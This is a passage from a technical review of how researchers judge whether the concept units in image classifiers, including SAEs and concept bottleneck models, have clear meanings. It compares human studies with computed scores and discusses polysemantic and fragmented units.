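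Agreeing on a concept's name is also different from recognising the concept. Elisha and colleagues collected descriptions only for concepts that participants had marked as recognisable, so people who saw no theme don't affect the similarity scores. A method could have high agreement even if only a few of its concepts are obvious and the rest are so unclear that nobody describes them. Studies therefore need to report the share of recognisable concepts alongside the agreement, as this one does.

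### Why the tests can disagree

Whether ACE's or MCD's concepts seem clearer can depend on the test. Participants recognised more of MCD's concepts but were much better at matching ACE's. The difference in matching was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the difference in recognition was not (p = 0.35), so the reversal may be partly chance. Another plausible reason is that the descriptions of different MCD concepts were more alike than those of different ACE concepts, a difference that was also significant. If several of MCD's concepts for a class look like "the animal's body", people can recognise each one but can't tell which one a highlighted region belongs to.

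People tend to rate vague themes highly. If ten photographs all show animals, many people will agree that they share something, even if the unit responds to only some animals or to something else in the photographs. Two people can also give the same high rating for different reasons. One concept in the model of De Santis and colleagues groups together close-ups of small animals. A participant who noticed the small animals and one who noticed the close-ups might both rate it 4 out of 5, and only their descriptions would show the difference.

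Elisha and colleagues also collected ratings, which look better than the recognition scores. Participants gave ConEx's concept sets for ten classes an average of 8.3 out of 10 for clarity, but people in the matching study failed to recognise about 30% of its concepts. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the ratings were for sets of concepts for a class, while the matching study tested single concepts. The ratings also had no baseline, so we can't know what an ordinary or a deliberately bad set would have scored.

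In an odd-one-out test, participants can identify the intruder by any visible difference, including one unrelated to the concept. Even a polysemantic unit can pass. For example, the unit that Rao and colleagues' model called "conversation" responds both to people facing each other and to telephones. If a question showed two photographs of people, two of telephones and one of a tractor, most participants would correctly choose the tractor, even though the unit's own images have two themes. The answer would be less obvious with three photographs of telephones, one of a pair of people and one of a tractor. The result therefore depends on which images are drawn and how different the intruder is from them.

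Naming has the opposite weakness, because some clear concepts have no common word. An upward-facing curve is easy to recognise once a map highlights it, but people might call it "curve", "smile", "bowl" or "arc". These answers would count as disagreement in the similarity score, even if everyone had seen the same shape. People also tend to name objects first. One unit in De Santis and colleagues' model responds to animals and objects on dark backgrounds. A participant asked to name the concept might write "animals" or "no pattern", yet could easily spot an intruder on a white background.

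For these reasons, a low score on one test is weak evidence that a unit has no theme. A unit that does badly on naming but well on odd-one-out questions with carefully chosen intruders probably has a theme that is hard to name. High ratings with conflicting descriptions suggest a theme too vague to be of much use. A good combined test would ask for a description first, then give tasks with a correct answer, and ask for the rating last, so that participants think about what the theme is before saying how clear it is.

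### What the top images leave out

All four studies show participants the images that fit a concept best. *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025) objects that top-activating images hide what a unit does at lower activations, and gives "roundness" as an example. Suppose a unit's top ten images show balls, oranges and a full moon, so most people would say it detects round things. The same unit might reach a third of its highest activation on a photograph of a car. The top ten images can't show whether it is responding to the wheels, the curved roof, or something that isn't round.

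An explanation of a single image often depends on the missing range. A weakly active unit can still be among the five largest contributors if its weight is large, like "districts" in the invented football-field list. Participants may have judged that unit only on images where it was very active, so their judgments may not apply to the image being explained.

The images that activate a concept most strongly can make it look narrower than it is. De Santis and colleagues trained their model to add two handwritten digits shown side by side. It learned one concept for each digit, but each concept's top images contained that digit twice. Someone who saw only pairs of nines could reasonably conclude that the concept was "ninety-nine" or "two identical digits". The concepts also work when the digit appears once. For a picture of a two and a six, the model used its concepts for "two" and "six" to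 get eight.

Top images can also make a unit's meaning look clearer than it is. In the same paper, a concept whose top images show trucks became active on a photograph of a turtle. Its contribution to the class "turtle" was negative, so it counted against the correct label. A study based on the top images would have given this concept a good score without revealing that it also responded to the turtle.

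The most direct remedy is to sample images from the whole range of activation. A researcher could divide the images that activate a unit into five bands, from strongest to weakest, and draw three from each. Judges would describe the theme of the strongest band and then mark which of the other images fit that description. For the handwritten digits, the weaker bands should contain single nines, which would show that the concept doesn't need two. For the round unit, the description might fit nearly every image in the upper bands and hardly any in the lowest. The researcher could then report how weak the activation can get before the description stops fitting, instead of giving the unit a single score.

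This approach would require judges to look at 15 images per unit instead of ten, so they could assess fewer units in the same time. Images from the lowest bands are also hard to judge without an attribution map, because a weak activation may come from a small object in a corner or from a faint resemblance. A unit shouldn't fail because of activations too small to ever affect a decision, so each band's result should be interpreted alongside how much the unit contributes at that level.

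Sampling only from images that activate the unit would still miss gaps such as the dog unit's failure to respond to Dalmatians. To find these gaps, the researcher has to collect images that fit the judges' description and check how many don't activate the unit.

Another possible remedy is to have judges predict the unit's behaviour. They would study the top images, then see pairs of new images from different bands and choose the image in each pair that activates the unit more strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. Judges wouldn't need a word for the theme, which avoids the main weakness of naming, and they couldn't succeed just by noticing that one image looks unusual. A judge who understood the round unit should rank a ball above a car and a car above a brick. If the judge did well on pairs that included a top image but no better than chance on pairs from the lower bands, the theme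 would describe only the unit's strongest responses.

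## Can a computed score tell whether a concept has a clear meaning?

People can test only a small share of a model's concept units. The FaCT study covered 200 SAE units, but a single layer of that model can hold 16,384. Researchers have therefore developed scores that a computer can calculate for every unit.

Most of these scores use a network other than the classifier to compare a unit's top-activating images. This network turns each image into a vector, and the unit scores well if the vectors point in similar directions. Other scores count the different meanings a language model finds in the images, or compare the unit's activity with labels people have given the images.

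To see how the scores work, suppose a unit responds to two photographs of telephones, A and B, and two of people talking, C and D, much like the "conversation" unit in Rao and colleagues' model. The cosine between the vectors is 0.9 for A and B, 0.9 for C and D, and 0.1 for each of the four pairs that mix telephones and people.

### The C²-score

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues developed the C²-score to measure whether a unit responds to the same kind of thing in different images. It uses DINOv2, a vision network trained on images without labels, to produce a vector h(p) for every pixel p. An attribution map gives the share m(p) of the unit's activation that comes from each pixel. The vector for image I is the weighted average

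e(I) = sum over all pixels of m(p) × h(p)

If the map marks only the telephone, the rest of the photograph has no effect on the vector. The next step compares the images:

consistency = sum over all pairs I ≠ J of s(I) × s(J) × cos(e(I), e(J))

Here s(I) is image I's share of the unit's total activation, so images that activate the unit strongly count for more. The sum includes each pair twice, once in each order. If the shares of A, B, C and D are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the two pairs with a common theme add 0.252 and the four mixed pairs add 0.042, so the consistency is 0.294.

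The last step subtracts the consistency of a random concept, which has a random attribution map on every image. This baseline is 0.0005 over the whole ImageNet test set, but it averages 0.40 when all the images come from one class, because photographs of the same kind of object look alike. Some older methods find separate concepts for each class, and without the subtraction they would score an average of 0.40 even if their concepts were random.

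As printed, the formula leaves out the comparison of each image with itself but doesn't rescale the weights, so even a perfect unit scores below 1. The highest possible consistency is 0.70 for the shares in the example and 0.90 for ten equally active images. This slightly disadvantages units that respond to few images. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues limit the problem by using at least ten images when a unit has that many and dropping units with fewer than five.

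In the last block of a ResNet-50 image classifier, the average C²-score was 0.09 for the network's own channels and 0.37 for FaCT's SAE units. To test whether the score matches people's judgments, the researchers compared its ranking of late-layer units with each participant's ratings from their user study. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was positive for all 38 participants, above 0.4 for 33 and above 0.7 for 20.

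This is good evidence that the score follows people's ratings in late layers, though each correlation is imprecise. Each participant rated only a little over 20 late-layer concepts, so a correlation of 0.4 can easily be chance. Participants who received the same set of questions rated the same units, so the 38 results aren't independent. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't design the study to test the score. The comparison also leaves out early-layer units.

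### Clarity and polysemanticity in SemanticLens

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use a simpler score called clarity. They crop each top-activating image to the part that activated the unit and pass the crops through a second network, by default DINOv2. Clarity is the average cosine over all pairs of crops, with no weighting by activation. For the four photographs, it is

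(2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1) / 6 = 0.37

Their polysemanticity score looks for separate themes. A clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into two groups and adds up the vectors in each, which gives one vector per group, g₁ and g₂. Then

polysemanticity = 1 − cos(g₁, g₂)

If the algorithm separates the telephones from the people, the cosine between the two sums is 0.11, so the polysemanticity is 0.89.

Dreyer and colleagues compared their measures with human judgments in three studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. In the clarity study, participants rated sets of images and chose the clearer of two sets. In the polysemanticity study, they decided whether 20 image crops showed one theme, two, three or more, or none. In the study of similarity between units, they saw three grids of images, two from the same unit and one from another, and tried to find the odd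 one out. The researchers report correlations above 0.74 between the computed measures and the human judgments.

The researchers' filtering may have inflated these correlations. They kept 218 of 306 sets of answers. Most of the filters used questions with a known answer, which is a reasonable way to remove careless participants. But in the polysemanticity study, the examples of a single theme came from the units with the highest computed clarity. Participants who often saw several themes in those units could be excluded, so the filter may have removed some attentive people who disagreed with the score.

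In the odd-one-out study, people found the right grid 85.6% of the time, while a rule based on the computed similarities was right more than 97% of the time. The researchers suggest that computed measures can be more reliable than people, which may be true for deciding which images came from the same unit. But a measure of clarity has to predict what people will understand. If DINOv2 rates a unit's images as similar but people don't, the concept isn't clear to people. The computed similarity was also worse than participants' own confidence at identifying the questions that people found hard.

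### Counting the meanings in a unit

*CoE* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses words instead of vectors to measure how many meanings a unit has. Its method, Chain-of-Explanation, writes an explanation of a decision from the units that mattered in several layers. For each unit, it shows GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, 15 image patches that represent the unit. GPT-4o gives three short descriptions of each patch, concentrating on what the patches have in common. The descriptions can refer to 13 kinds of feature, including objects, colours, textures and positions. A smaller language model then merges descriptions that mean the same thing.

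If p(i) is the share of descriptions that have meaning i, and M is the number of different meanings, the score is

entropy = −[sum over all meanings of p(i) × log p(i)] / log M

Entropy is high when the descriptions are spread evenly over many meanings and low when a few meanings dominate. A unit whose patches mostly showed sharks and water scored 0.81, and another with more varied patches scored 0.95.

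Without a correction, a unit with only two equally common meanings would score 1, the same as a unit with 15. Yu and colleagues therefore add placeholder meanings, each counted once, until there are at least as many meanings as patches. The correction also raises the scores of very consistent units. For example, if GPT-4o described all 15 patches as "shark", "water" and "blue", the unit would still score 0.70, partly because the formula treats three descriptions of the same scene as three meanings. Scores in a ResNet-152 ranged from about 0.5 to 1.

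The researchers also asked people which unit in each of 300 pairs was more polysemantic. The score matched their answers for 75% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The score is therefore useful for comparing large groups of units, but it would put two individual units in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

The table compares all four measures for the telephone-and-people unit and two other invented units. One has a single loose theme, with a cosine of 0.6 between every pair of images, and the other has no theme, with a cosine of 0.1. The C²-scores use the same activation shares as before, and the entropy assumes one description per image.

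| Unit | C²-score | Clarity | Polysemanticity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One theme | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Two themes | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| No theme | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Polysemanticity is nearly the same for images with two themes as for images with none, because unrelated images form dissimilar groups however the algorithm sorts them. Clarity separates those cases, but it can't distinguish two tight themes from one very loose theme. If every pair of images had a cosine of 0.37, clarity would be the same as for the telephones and people, while polysemanticity would fall to 0.46. The two measures are therefore more useful together. In the study by Dreyer and colleagues, polysemanticity was better than clarity at finding the units in which people saw several themes.

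### Comparing units with human labels

A score can also be based on concepts that people have already labelled. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used the bird photographs described earlier, which are labelled with 312 attributes, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. They treated a unit as active on an image if its activation was above zero, and looked for the units whose activity best matched each label.

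The match depends on two numbers. Precision is the share of the images activating the unit that have the label, and recall is the share of the images with the label that activate the unit. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the first three of four bird photographs show a striped belly, and a unit is active on the first, second and fourth. Precision and recall are both 2/3, so F1 is 0.67. Suppose a second unit is active only on the third photograph. If the pair counts as active whenever either unit is, precision becomes 3/4 and recall becomes 1, which raises F1 to 0.86.

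Klotz and colleagues group units because an SAE may divide one concept among several. They add one unit at a time as long as F1 improves, up to three units in the main experiments. When they raised the limit to 20 for one SAE, about half of the bird attributes used no more than five units, but a few used more than ten. A good group score doesn't mean that each unit is clear by itself. A local explanation lists single units, so the F1 score of the best single unit is more relevant to it.

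Unlike scores based only on top-activating images, matching uses every image in the dataset, so it accounts for weak activations and can reveal gaps, such as a dog unit that stays inactive on Dalmatians. But a unit can match a label for the wrong reason. If most of the birds with webbed feet appear on water, a unit that responds to water will match "webbed feet" fairly well.

To test for this, the researchers used Flux2, an image-editing model, to change one thing in a photograph. They made 2,933 pairs of bird images in which one attribute changes, such as a plain breast becoming spotted, and 2,534 pairs of COCO images in which one kind of object disappears. The units matched to "spotted breast" should switch on when the spots appear, and those matched to "plain breast" should switch off. The TAPAScore (Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score) measures whether this happens:

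TAPAScore = average change for added concepts − average change for removed concepts

For a single pair, the change is 1 if the matched group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it does neither. Perfect responses would therefore score 2 on the birds and 1 on COCO, where the edits only remove things.

The researchers also checked whether several scores differed between trained SAEs and two meaningless cases, an untrained SAE and random activations. The F1 match dropped clearly for both, and the TAPAScore fell to nearly zero. The MonoSemanticity score, an older measure, hardly changed. The C²-score and clarity may have the same weakness, because they are also based on the similarity of the images that activate a unit. An untrained unit is a random direction in CLIP's space, and the images furthest along that direction probably also resemble each other to some extent.

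The check didn't include the C²-score or clarity, so the result doesn't show that they would fail. Klotz and colleagues also averaged the MonoSemanticity score over whole SAEs, and they note that it wasn't designed for this. But anyone who uses a similarity score should also calculate it for an untrained SAE, to see how high it can get without learned concepts.

A good match with the labels didn't guarantee the right response to edited images. In one type of SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations, the match with the bird attributes improved as the SAE grew, up to 2,048 units, but the TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Across all the SAEs tested on COCO, the correlation between the label match and the TAPAScore was near zero for groups of units and negative for single units.

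Some of the edited images are also flawed. The researchers rechecked a sample of bird pairs that had passed an automatic filter and rejected 10.7% of them. A unit may therefore fail to respond because the edit didn't work, or it may respond to something the edit changed by accident.

The main limit of this approach is that it can only find labelled concepts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues show consistent units for grass, for helmets and for the windows of a minivan, none of which are labelled in a dataset of object parts. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't match such concepts. A poor match is therefore weak evidence that a unit has no clear meaning.

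### What similarity scores leave out

The C²-score, clarity and polysemanticity don't use the concept's name, so a unit that responds only to arch bridges would get the same scores whether it was named "bridge" or "prague". Parchami-Araghi and colleagues describe one FaCT unit as showing limbs, but when they applied an automatic naming method to it, the best of the top three suggestions was "flexible". The scores wouldn't reflect that poor name either. Matching against labels does test names, because each label is a possible name for the unit.

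Similar images can also leave the theme uncertain. If a unit's top images all show brown dogs on grass, the unit will get a high clarity score, but it could be responding to dogs, brown fur or grass. The C²-score reduces this problem by using the attribution map, which can separate the dog from the grass but not the dog from its fur.

The scores also depend on which images the second network places close together. Dreyer and colleagues describe a unit that responds both to mops and to the Komondor, a dog whose white coat looks like a mop. A person can see the connection, but a network that mainly groups images by the kind of object they show could give the unit a low score. When the researchers compared several networks' scores for how similar units are, those from newer and more capable versions of CLIP matched people's judgments better.

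Abstract concepts can also get low clarity scores because their images can look very different from one another. Dreyer and colleagues intend this, since the common theme is hard to see. This makes sense for measuring how quickly a person would recognise the theme from the images alone, but less sense for a local explanation, where a name such as "conversation" can make the theme obvious.

### Setting a cut-off

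To count how many of a model's concepts are coherent, a researcher has to choose a cut-off score, and none of the formulas provides a natural one. The same score can also mean different things depending on the images. A raw consistency of 0.40 is no better than chance when all the images come from one class, but it would be a good result for images from all over ImageNet. Subtracting the random baseline corrects for this on average, although the baseline varies between classes with a standard deviation of 0.12.

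A cut-off therefore has to come from human judgments. A researcher could randomly sample units across the whole range of scores, have people judge them, and find the share they consider coherent at each level. The sampled units should be the same kind as those the cut-off will be used on, and their scores should come from the same second network. The researcher should then confirm the result on a separate sample.

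Suppose people find 90% of a model's high-scoring units coherent, 50% of its middle-scoring units and 10% of its low-scoring units, and that these groups make up 30%, 40% and 30% of the units. A strict cut-off that passes only the high-scoring group would count 30% of the units as coherent, and a lenient one that also passes the middle group would count 70%. Weighting each group's share by the fraction people find coherent gives 50%. The score can therefore estimate the total well, but for any single unit in the middle group it does no better than chance, so a person still has to look at the images.

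## Is a concept with several meanings a failure when only one applies to the image?

Suppose a classifier uses the concept "conversation" to explain its decision about a photograph of two people talking. In Rao and colleagues' model, the unit with that name also responds to telephones, so a score designed to detect separate themes might count it as polysemantic. But the photograph contains no telephone, and the explanation seems sensible.

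An ambiguous, or polysemous, name is a different problem from a polysemantic unit, such as one that responds to both gulls and cars. If a unit named "crane" responds only to construction machines, renaming it "construction crane" is enough. Fixing a polysemantic unit requires splitting it or retraining the model.

### Why units take on several meanings

Networks produce polysemantic units mainly because they have more concepts to represent than they have units. Two concepts can share a unit with little harm if they rarely matter for the same decision.

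*MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a type of classifier called QPM, which their earlier model CHiQPM also builds on. A QPM gives each class at most five features, usually out of 50, and every feature a class uses has the same weight. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, each feature is shared by 100 classes on average. Training rewards a feature for activating on images of all its classes, but no person could name one thing that matters equally to so many. The network can meet this demand by making the feature activate when any of several things is present.

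The CHiQPM paper describes another cause. When two classes share all but one of their features, training can tell them apart only through the feature that differs. In a toy example based on typical activations for bird photographs, Norrenbrock and colleagues found that this feature received a training signal about 4,000 times as strong as the shared ones. Training therefore pushes a feature that should detect only a cowbird's red eye to respond to anything else typical of that cowbird. They added a term to the training objective that spreads the signal over all the features of the class. The features then matched human-labelled attributes better (3.8 instead of 3.0 on their measure), and accuracy stayed the same.

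### The case for judging only the active meaning

A local explanation covers one decision about one image. If the attribution map for a unit labeled "conversation" marks the two people in the image, the reader can see what the unit responded to. The unit also responds to telephones in other images, but they played no part in its activation here. Its reported contribution is still correct, because the unit did add that amount to the class score.

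CHiQPM's explanations include a separate map for each feature. In a photograph of a bronzed cowbird whose red eye is hard to see, the maps show clear evidence for a group of black birds, but the red-eye feature barely activates. The reader can see why the model doesn't clearly favor one black bird over another, even if that feature detects something else in other photographs.

This argument works only if the reader has a map, and many explanations are only lists of words. The map also has to be accurate. When Norrenbrock and colleagues applied QPM to a Swin Transformer, a different kind of network from the ones they mainly used, the quality of the maps varied a lot. Even a good map shows only where the unit responded. If it marks a bird's head, the unit could be detecting the eye, the beak or the colour of the feathers.

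### The case for counting every meaning

The argument against this view is that a unit has only one weight for each class, whichever of its meanings is active. Suppose a "conversation" unit responds to both telephones and people talking, and the model learns a large weight from it to the class "phone booth" because phone booths contain telephones. Two people talking in a park will then raise the "phone booth" score as much as a telephone would, if the unit responds equally strongly to both.

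In a QPM, this false support is easy to write down. If a feature is active because of one of its meanings, then for each class that uses the feature,

false support = the feature's activation, if the class does not share that meaning, and 0 if it does

A local explanation usually hides this. If the model correctly chooses "park", the explanation lists the concepts that raised the score for "park", so the reader doesn't see that "conversation" raised the score for "phone booth". If "conversation" raises that score enough to make "phone booth" the prediction, it will appear in the list and look reasonable beside the label. Only the map will show that the unit responded to two people and not to a telephone.

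### What happens when the meanings are separated

MonoQPM measures the cost of this false support by splitting the features of a trained QPM and checking whether its predictions improve. It handles each feature separately:

1. It collects the training images that the model classifies correctly and whose class uses the feature.
2. For each image, it records how much of each channel in the earlier layers is active, and compresses this long list into the single number that best separates the classes.
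3. It sorts these numbers into clusters, using a standard criterion that penalises extra clusters to decide how many there are.
4. It treats each cluster as one meaning and links it to the classes whose images fall there often enough.

A class can fit more than one meaning of the same feature. For example, one feature splits into a cluster of white seabirds and a cluster of sparrows, but the parakeet auklet, a small seabird, belongs to both.

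For each new image, MonoQPM finds the highest-scoring class among those that use a given feature. It keeps the feature's activation for the meanings linked to that class. For the other meanings, it substitutes the value the feature has when it detects nothing, which removes the false support.

Norrenbrock and colleagues tested the splitting on CUBCars, a dataset they made by combining photographs of 200 bird species and 196 kinds of car. They assume that birds and cars share no concepts except colour. Colour does little to identify a kind of car, since cars of the same kind come in many colours, so a feature used for both birds and cars almost certainly has at least two meanings. A QPM trained on the mixture learned many such features. In three different networks, MonoQPM separated the birds from the cars in all of these features, without using information about which dataset a class came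 from.

This was a fairly easy test, because birds and cars look very different and the compression step uses the class labels. The evidence for finer distinctions is weaker. On birds alone, the researchers measured how similar the human-labelled attributes were for classes that shared a meaning. The average similarity rose from 0.64 before splitting to 0.70 after.

The number of meanings a feature has is also uncertain. MonoQPM found an average of 2.6 per feature on CUBCars and 4.9 on ImageNet, but it split one CUBCars feature into three clusters, two of which were used for exactly the same classes. Separating those two does not affect the model's predictions.

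A prediction set is a list of classes that contains the right one at a chosen rate, called the coverage. At the same coverage, a smaller set rules out more wrong classes. In the main result, MonoQPM reached 88% coverage on ImageNet with sets 66% as large as those of the original QPM.

The method behind this figure, APS, adds classes in order of probability for as long as their total stays within a limit. Suppose the limit is 92%, and a model gives two kinds of gull 70% and 22%, with the remaining 8% spread thinly over hundreds of other classes. The set contains only the two gulls. Now suppose that false support gives 20 kinds of car 0.5% each, and everything else shrinks in proportion. The gulls fall to 63% and 19.8%, and the set grows to include 18 cars. (In practice each model gets its own limit, which can offset some of this growth.)

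The researchers chose APS because it is unusually sensitive to small scores on unlikely classes. They also tested THR, which is much less sensitive to them. On a measure spanning all coverage levels, splitting improved the ImageNet result by 20% for APS but only 4% for THR. With CHiQPM on ImageNet, sets with 85% coverage averaged 26.8 classes under APS and 1.9 under THR.

Splitting also never changes the top-ranked class, because MonoQPM keeps all of that class's features at full strength. The experiment therefore can't show how often mixed meanings cause wrong predictions. It does show that they make the model worse at ruling out classes that were already unlikely. This matters little to someone who wants to know why the model chose "gull", but more to a doctor working from a list of possible diagnoses.

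MonoQPM can also pick the wrong meaning when the model makes a mistake. Suppose the model classifies a gull as a car, partly because of a feature that responds to both. Since MonoQPM chooses the meaning from the highest-scoring class, it would present the feature as evidence of a car. The researchers suggest that a later version could use the model's internal activations for the image instead.

A judge can already do something similar by using a map to check whether the meaning active in the image supports the predicted class. If it does, the concept makes sense for this image, even though the unit is polysemantic. If the map for a supposed car feature marks a gull, the concept has failed, even if its name fits the label.

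### One concept spread over several units

The opposite problem occurs when several units share one concept. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) studies this in SAEs that work on small patches of an image. The unit that best matches "grass" may be active on only part of a lawn, while other units cover the rest.

This can distort a local explanation even when each unit is clear. In the invented football-field example, "nfl" contributed 2.4 to the logit, more than any other concept. If three units shared that contribution equally, each would add 0.8, and they would take three of the five places in the list. If six units shared it equally, each would add 0.4, and at most one would make the list, in last place. The most important reason for the decision would then be almost missing from the list, although its total contribution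 hadn't changed.

Mencattini and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how SAEs are trained. The usual objective scores each patch separately, so shuffling an image's patches would not change the score. It also doesn't favour one unit that covers a whole lawn over several that each cover a piece. But neighbouring patches usually show the same thing, and the researchers confirmed that the patches' activations are related too.

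Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, describes each patch i with two sets of unit activations. The first, s(i), represents what the patch has in common with its neighbours, and the second, r(i), represents local details such as edges and small objects. Training adds the penalty

(μ/2) × [sum over neighbouring patches i and j of (‖s(i) − s(j)‖² − ‖r(i) − r(j)‖²) + κ‖R‖²]

The first term favours shared activations that change little from patch to patch, and the second favours local activations that differ. R contains the local activations of all the patches, and the last term stops them from growing without limit. The number μ sets the strength of the penalty, and κ is a constant that depends on how the patches are connected. The network estimates s(i) from the neighbouring patches alone and then uses r(i) to explain what is left.

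The researchers tested the method on scenes in which people had labelled every pixel. For each kind of object, they found the unit that matched the labels best and compared its F1 score with that of a simple classifier trained on the labels. In one common type of SAE, the best units averaged 57.5% of the classifier's score, and Spatial-SAE raised this to 65.4%. It also improved the match in the other three types they tested.

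They then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a multimodal language model from Anthropic, rate the best unit for each kind of object. They gave the model the seven images on which the unit was most active, with the active regions marked, and it returned two scores from 1 to 10.

| Score | Does the unit have one meaning? | Does the map fit the concept? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | One clear concept fits every image | Complete and tight in nearly every image |
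| 8–9 | One clear concept, with one near miss | Good in most images, with small gaps or spill |
| 6–7 | One concept fits most images | On the object in most images, but partial or loose |
| 4–5 | Half the images share a concept, or there are two groups of similar size | On the object about half the time |
| 2–3 | A loose resemblance, or three or more groups | Mostly misses the object or covers the whole image |
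| 1 | Nothing in common | No usable location |

Both scores rose for all four types of SAE. Haiku rated the units without being told which model each came from, but it rated each unit only once, and no people took part. The ratings also cover only the units that best matched a labelled object, so they don't describe a typical unit.

The second score has another weakness as a test for fragments, because Haiku judged each map against the concept it had inferred from the images, not the labelled object. A unit that covers only the heads of dogs could get 10 on both scores if Haiku described it as "dog heads". Comparing the map with the pixel labels would show that the unit misses the rest of the dog.

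The improvement also made the SAE's reproduction of the network less complete. Spatial-SAE reproduced only 52.4% of the variation in the network's activations, compared with 70.4% for the standard SAE. Mencattini and colleagues call this drop modest and show that most of the loss is in fine detail. But in a classifier that uses only the SAE's units, anything the SAE fails to reproduce can't contribute to a decision. In a simpler version of the model, making the penalty 100 times as strong made the activations follow the labelled regions more closely but caused the match with the labels to collapse, so a smooth map doesn't guarantee a meaningful concept.

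### Two units with the same name

When a name appears twice in an explanation, the two units may have different meanings, even if the model seems to have split one concept. For example, the two "bridges" units in Rao and colleagues' model each have a clear meaning of their own. Whether they appear as "bridges" twice, as "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge", or as "prague" and "lisbon" depends only on the vocabulary. The same pair could therefore look repetitive, informative or baffling, although each unit's contribution would be the same whichever names were used.

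When units have the same name, a judge should compare their top-activating images, and merge the units and add up their contributions only if the images show the same thing. In an explanation, merging by name alone would hide the difference between the two kinds of bridge. Rao and colleagues merged units with the same name when they compared their concepts with a set of labelled scene attributes, which makes sense if the labels are no finer than the names.

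The name changes show that the vocabulary alone can cause a poor name, but not how often this happens. Rao and colleagues show two pairs of units, the bridges and the trees, and the finer phrases describe differences already visible in the images. A larger general vocabulary would also contain more words like "prague", which are related to the images but misleading as names.

### Several meanings, or one that people have no word for

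Removing "bridge" from the vocabulary simulates the case where people have no word for a concept, except that anyone who looks at the images can still see the bridges. A theme that people have never noticed is harder to tell from a mixture of meanings. Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledged this limitation for CHiQPM. Comparing CHiQPM's features with labelled bird attributes can't distinguish the two, because either kind of feature may match the attributes poorly.

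MonoQPM is meant to distinguish these cases without using words. Suppose a feature responds to both black and brown birds. A language-based method might label them all "dark" and count one meaning. MonoQPM instead checks whether the images form separate clusters inside the network and whether splitting them improves the prediction sets. If both are true, it counts black and brown as two meanings.

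MonoQPM can also split a feature that a person might see as one concept. One feature responds near the eyes of both white water birds and birds that resemble flycatchers. It might detect eyes in general, or something different in each group, and a person can't tell which from the photographs. The internal activations form two clear clusters, so MonoQPM splits the feature.

However, the two groups could form separate clusters even if the feature detects the same thing in both, because the clusters are based on activity throughout the earlier layers, which also reflects the colour and shape of the rest of the bird. Splitting the feature could still improve the prediction sets, because it removes support from birds that look very different from the leading candidate. This is useful whether or not the feature has two meanings. Norrenbrock and colleagues recognise this kind of bias in a simpler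 comparison method that groups similar classes directly. MonoQPM doesn't do this, but its compression step looks for differences between classes, so the concern applies to it as well.

A more direct test would change only the part of the image that the feature responds to. Researchers could swap the eye regions between photographs of a white water bird and a flycatcher, adjust the colours to match, and see whether the feature stays active. If it stays equally active in both edited images, it probably detects one thing that the two groups share, even if people have no word for it. If each group's eye region activates the feature only on its own kind of bird, the feature probably has two meanings, or one that depends on the rest of the bird.

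## How is the whole explanation of an image rated?

To judge an explanation as a whole, researchers usually show people a photograph, the predicted class and the top concepts. Some ask people to choose between two explanations, some ask for ratings, and others set a task that a good explanation should make easier.

### Choosing between two explanations

Karadag and colleagues ran the largest of these studies. They compared three CBMs: the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues (LF-CBM); VLG-CBM, which ties concepts to visible evidence located in the image; and CBM-Suite, a 2026 model designed to avoid common mistakes in training CBMs. They took 100 photographs from each of three datasets: the bird dataset, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and Places365. They compared every pair of models on every photograph, which made 900 comparisons. Three people judged each comparison, giving 2,700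 votes.

For each comparison, participants saw the photograph, its true class, the class each model predicted, and up to five concepts behind each prediction. They chose the more useful explanation or marked the two as equally good or equally bad. The researchers preferred comparisons to a rating scale because participants would have struggled to apply the same standard across birds, objects and scenes.

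| Agreement among the three judges | Comparisons | One explanation preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 283 | 239 | 44 |
| Two of three agreed | 508 | 380 | 128 |
| No two agreed | 109 | | |
| Total | 900 | 619 | 172 |

By these counts, two people judging the same comparison gave the same answer about 50% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had chosen at random.

The 172 ties (19% of the comparisons) include both "equally good" and "equally bad" answers, because the researchers merged the two before comparing people with model judges. A tie can mean that both lists made sense or that neither did. A clear preference doesn't show that the chosen list made sense either, since it may only be the better of two bad lists. Karadag and colleagues acknowledge that a preferred explanation may be incomplete. Participants did record which kind of tie they meant, so separate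 counts would at least show how often they judged both explanations to be equally bad.

Preferences may also depend on which model was right. Participants knew the true class, and each model made mistakes about as often in the sample as in the full test. On Places365, the models were right only 42% to 55% of the time, so many comparisons must have paired a correct prediction with a wrong one. A participant could prefer the correct model's explanation just because "football field" is the right answer. Using only comparisons in which both models predicted the same class would remove this advantage, but results for those comparisons aren't reported separately.

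Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) also asked people to compare two models in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, the published version of the 2024 paper on discovered concepts mentioned earlier. Their classifier discovers its concepts and keeps only those that best fit each image. On ImageNet it uses an average of 42 out of 3,000 concepts per image, while LF-CBM uses more than 4,000. Participants rated which model was more comprehensible, on a scale from clearly one to clearly the other, and strongly preferred the new model to LF-CBM.

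LF-CBM presents concepts as phrases, while the new model presents them as image crops, which makes a fair comparison difficult. The researchers therefore used SigLIP, a network that matches images with text much as CLIP does, to find words for the crops or images for the phrases. This removes the difference in format but adds a possible source of error. If SigLIP attaches a poor phrase to a good set of crops, participants will blame the model for SigLIP's mistake.

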